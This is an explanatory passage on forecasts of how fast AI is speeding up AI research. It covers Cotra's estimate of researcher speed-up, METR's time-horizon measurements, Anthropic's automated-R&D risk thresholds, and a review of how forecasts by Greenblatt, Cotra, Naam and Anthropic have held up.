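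Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's estimate to infer how much researchers' work has sped up. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. If the pace of overall progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Whether the acceleration lasts depends on how much harder research gets.

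Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity, so their estimate is only weak support for Cotra's. Cotra's calculation also implies that AI's help must keep growing to hold progress at its new pace. If that help stopped growing, the acceleration would fade and look in hindsight like another bump. If it grew fast enough, progress would keep speeding up and could feel as abrupt as a jump, even if the curve was smooth when examined closely.

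Anthropic's safety policy depends on the same measurements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra thinks Anthropic has since crossed a higher threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerates progress.

### How the forecasts fared

Forecasters have misjudged the pace in both directions. The arguments for eight-hour horizons by August 2025 proved too optimistic, and in response Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days. From METR's revised figure for GPT-5, that rate gives a horizon of about seven and a half hours by February 2026, which is within the interval for Opus 4.6. Greenblatt also lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. According to Mowshowitz,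 Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, well below METR's main estimate for Anthropic.

Cotra's forecast of January 2026 looked too low within weeks. The long-run trend pointed to a best 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 in case the recent faster pace continued, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That was still below the forecast, but more than half of the year's expected doublings had already happened. The 24-hour forecast would be right only if the next doubling took almost eleven months. By March, Cotra had raised the guess to more than 100 hours.

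That forecast was almost certainly too low, because Naam's September estimate of the best models' 80% horizon was already longer than 24 hours. Nobody can score it exactly, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Anthropic made a bolder prediction in March 2025, when it said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed a Nobel Prize winner's in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the prediction and is sceptical of it. The period hasn't ended, and models have come much closer to that description in mathematics than in ordinary work such as the tasks Epoch's staff do.

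Whether AI progress is ahead of or behind the AI 2027 scenario depends on the measure. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings put AI's contribution to research several months ahead of the scenario. Naam's comparison put the 80% horizons of agents inside OpenAI and Google far behind it. Both could be right, because research can speed up a great deal while people still check and correct most of what agents do.

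If one of these forecasts is off by a factor of four on the time horizon, its timing is off by two doublings, or only six to nine months at the recent pace. But Cotra's forecast was for tasks that agents complete half the time, and Greenblatt's went no higher than an 80% success rate, so neither tested whether anyone can predict when agents will reach 99.9%.
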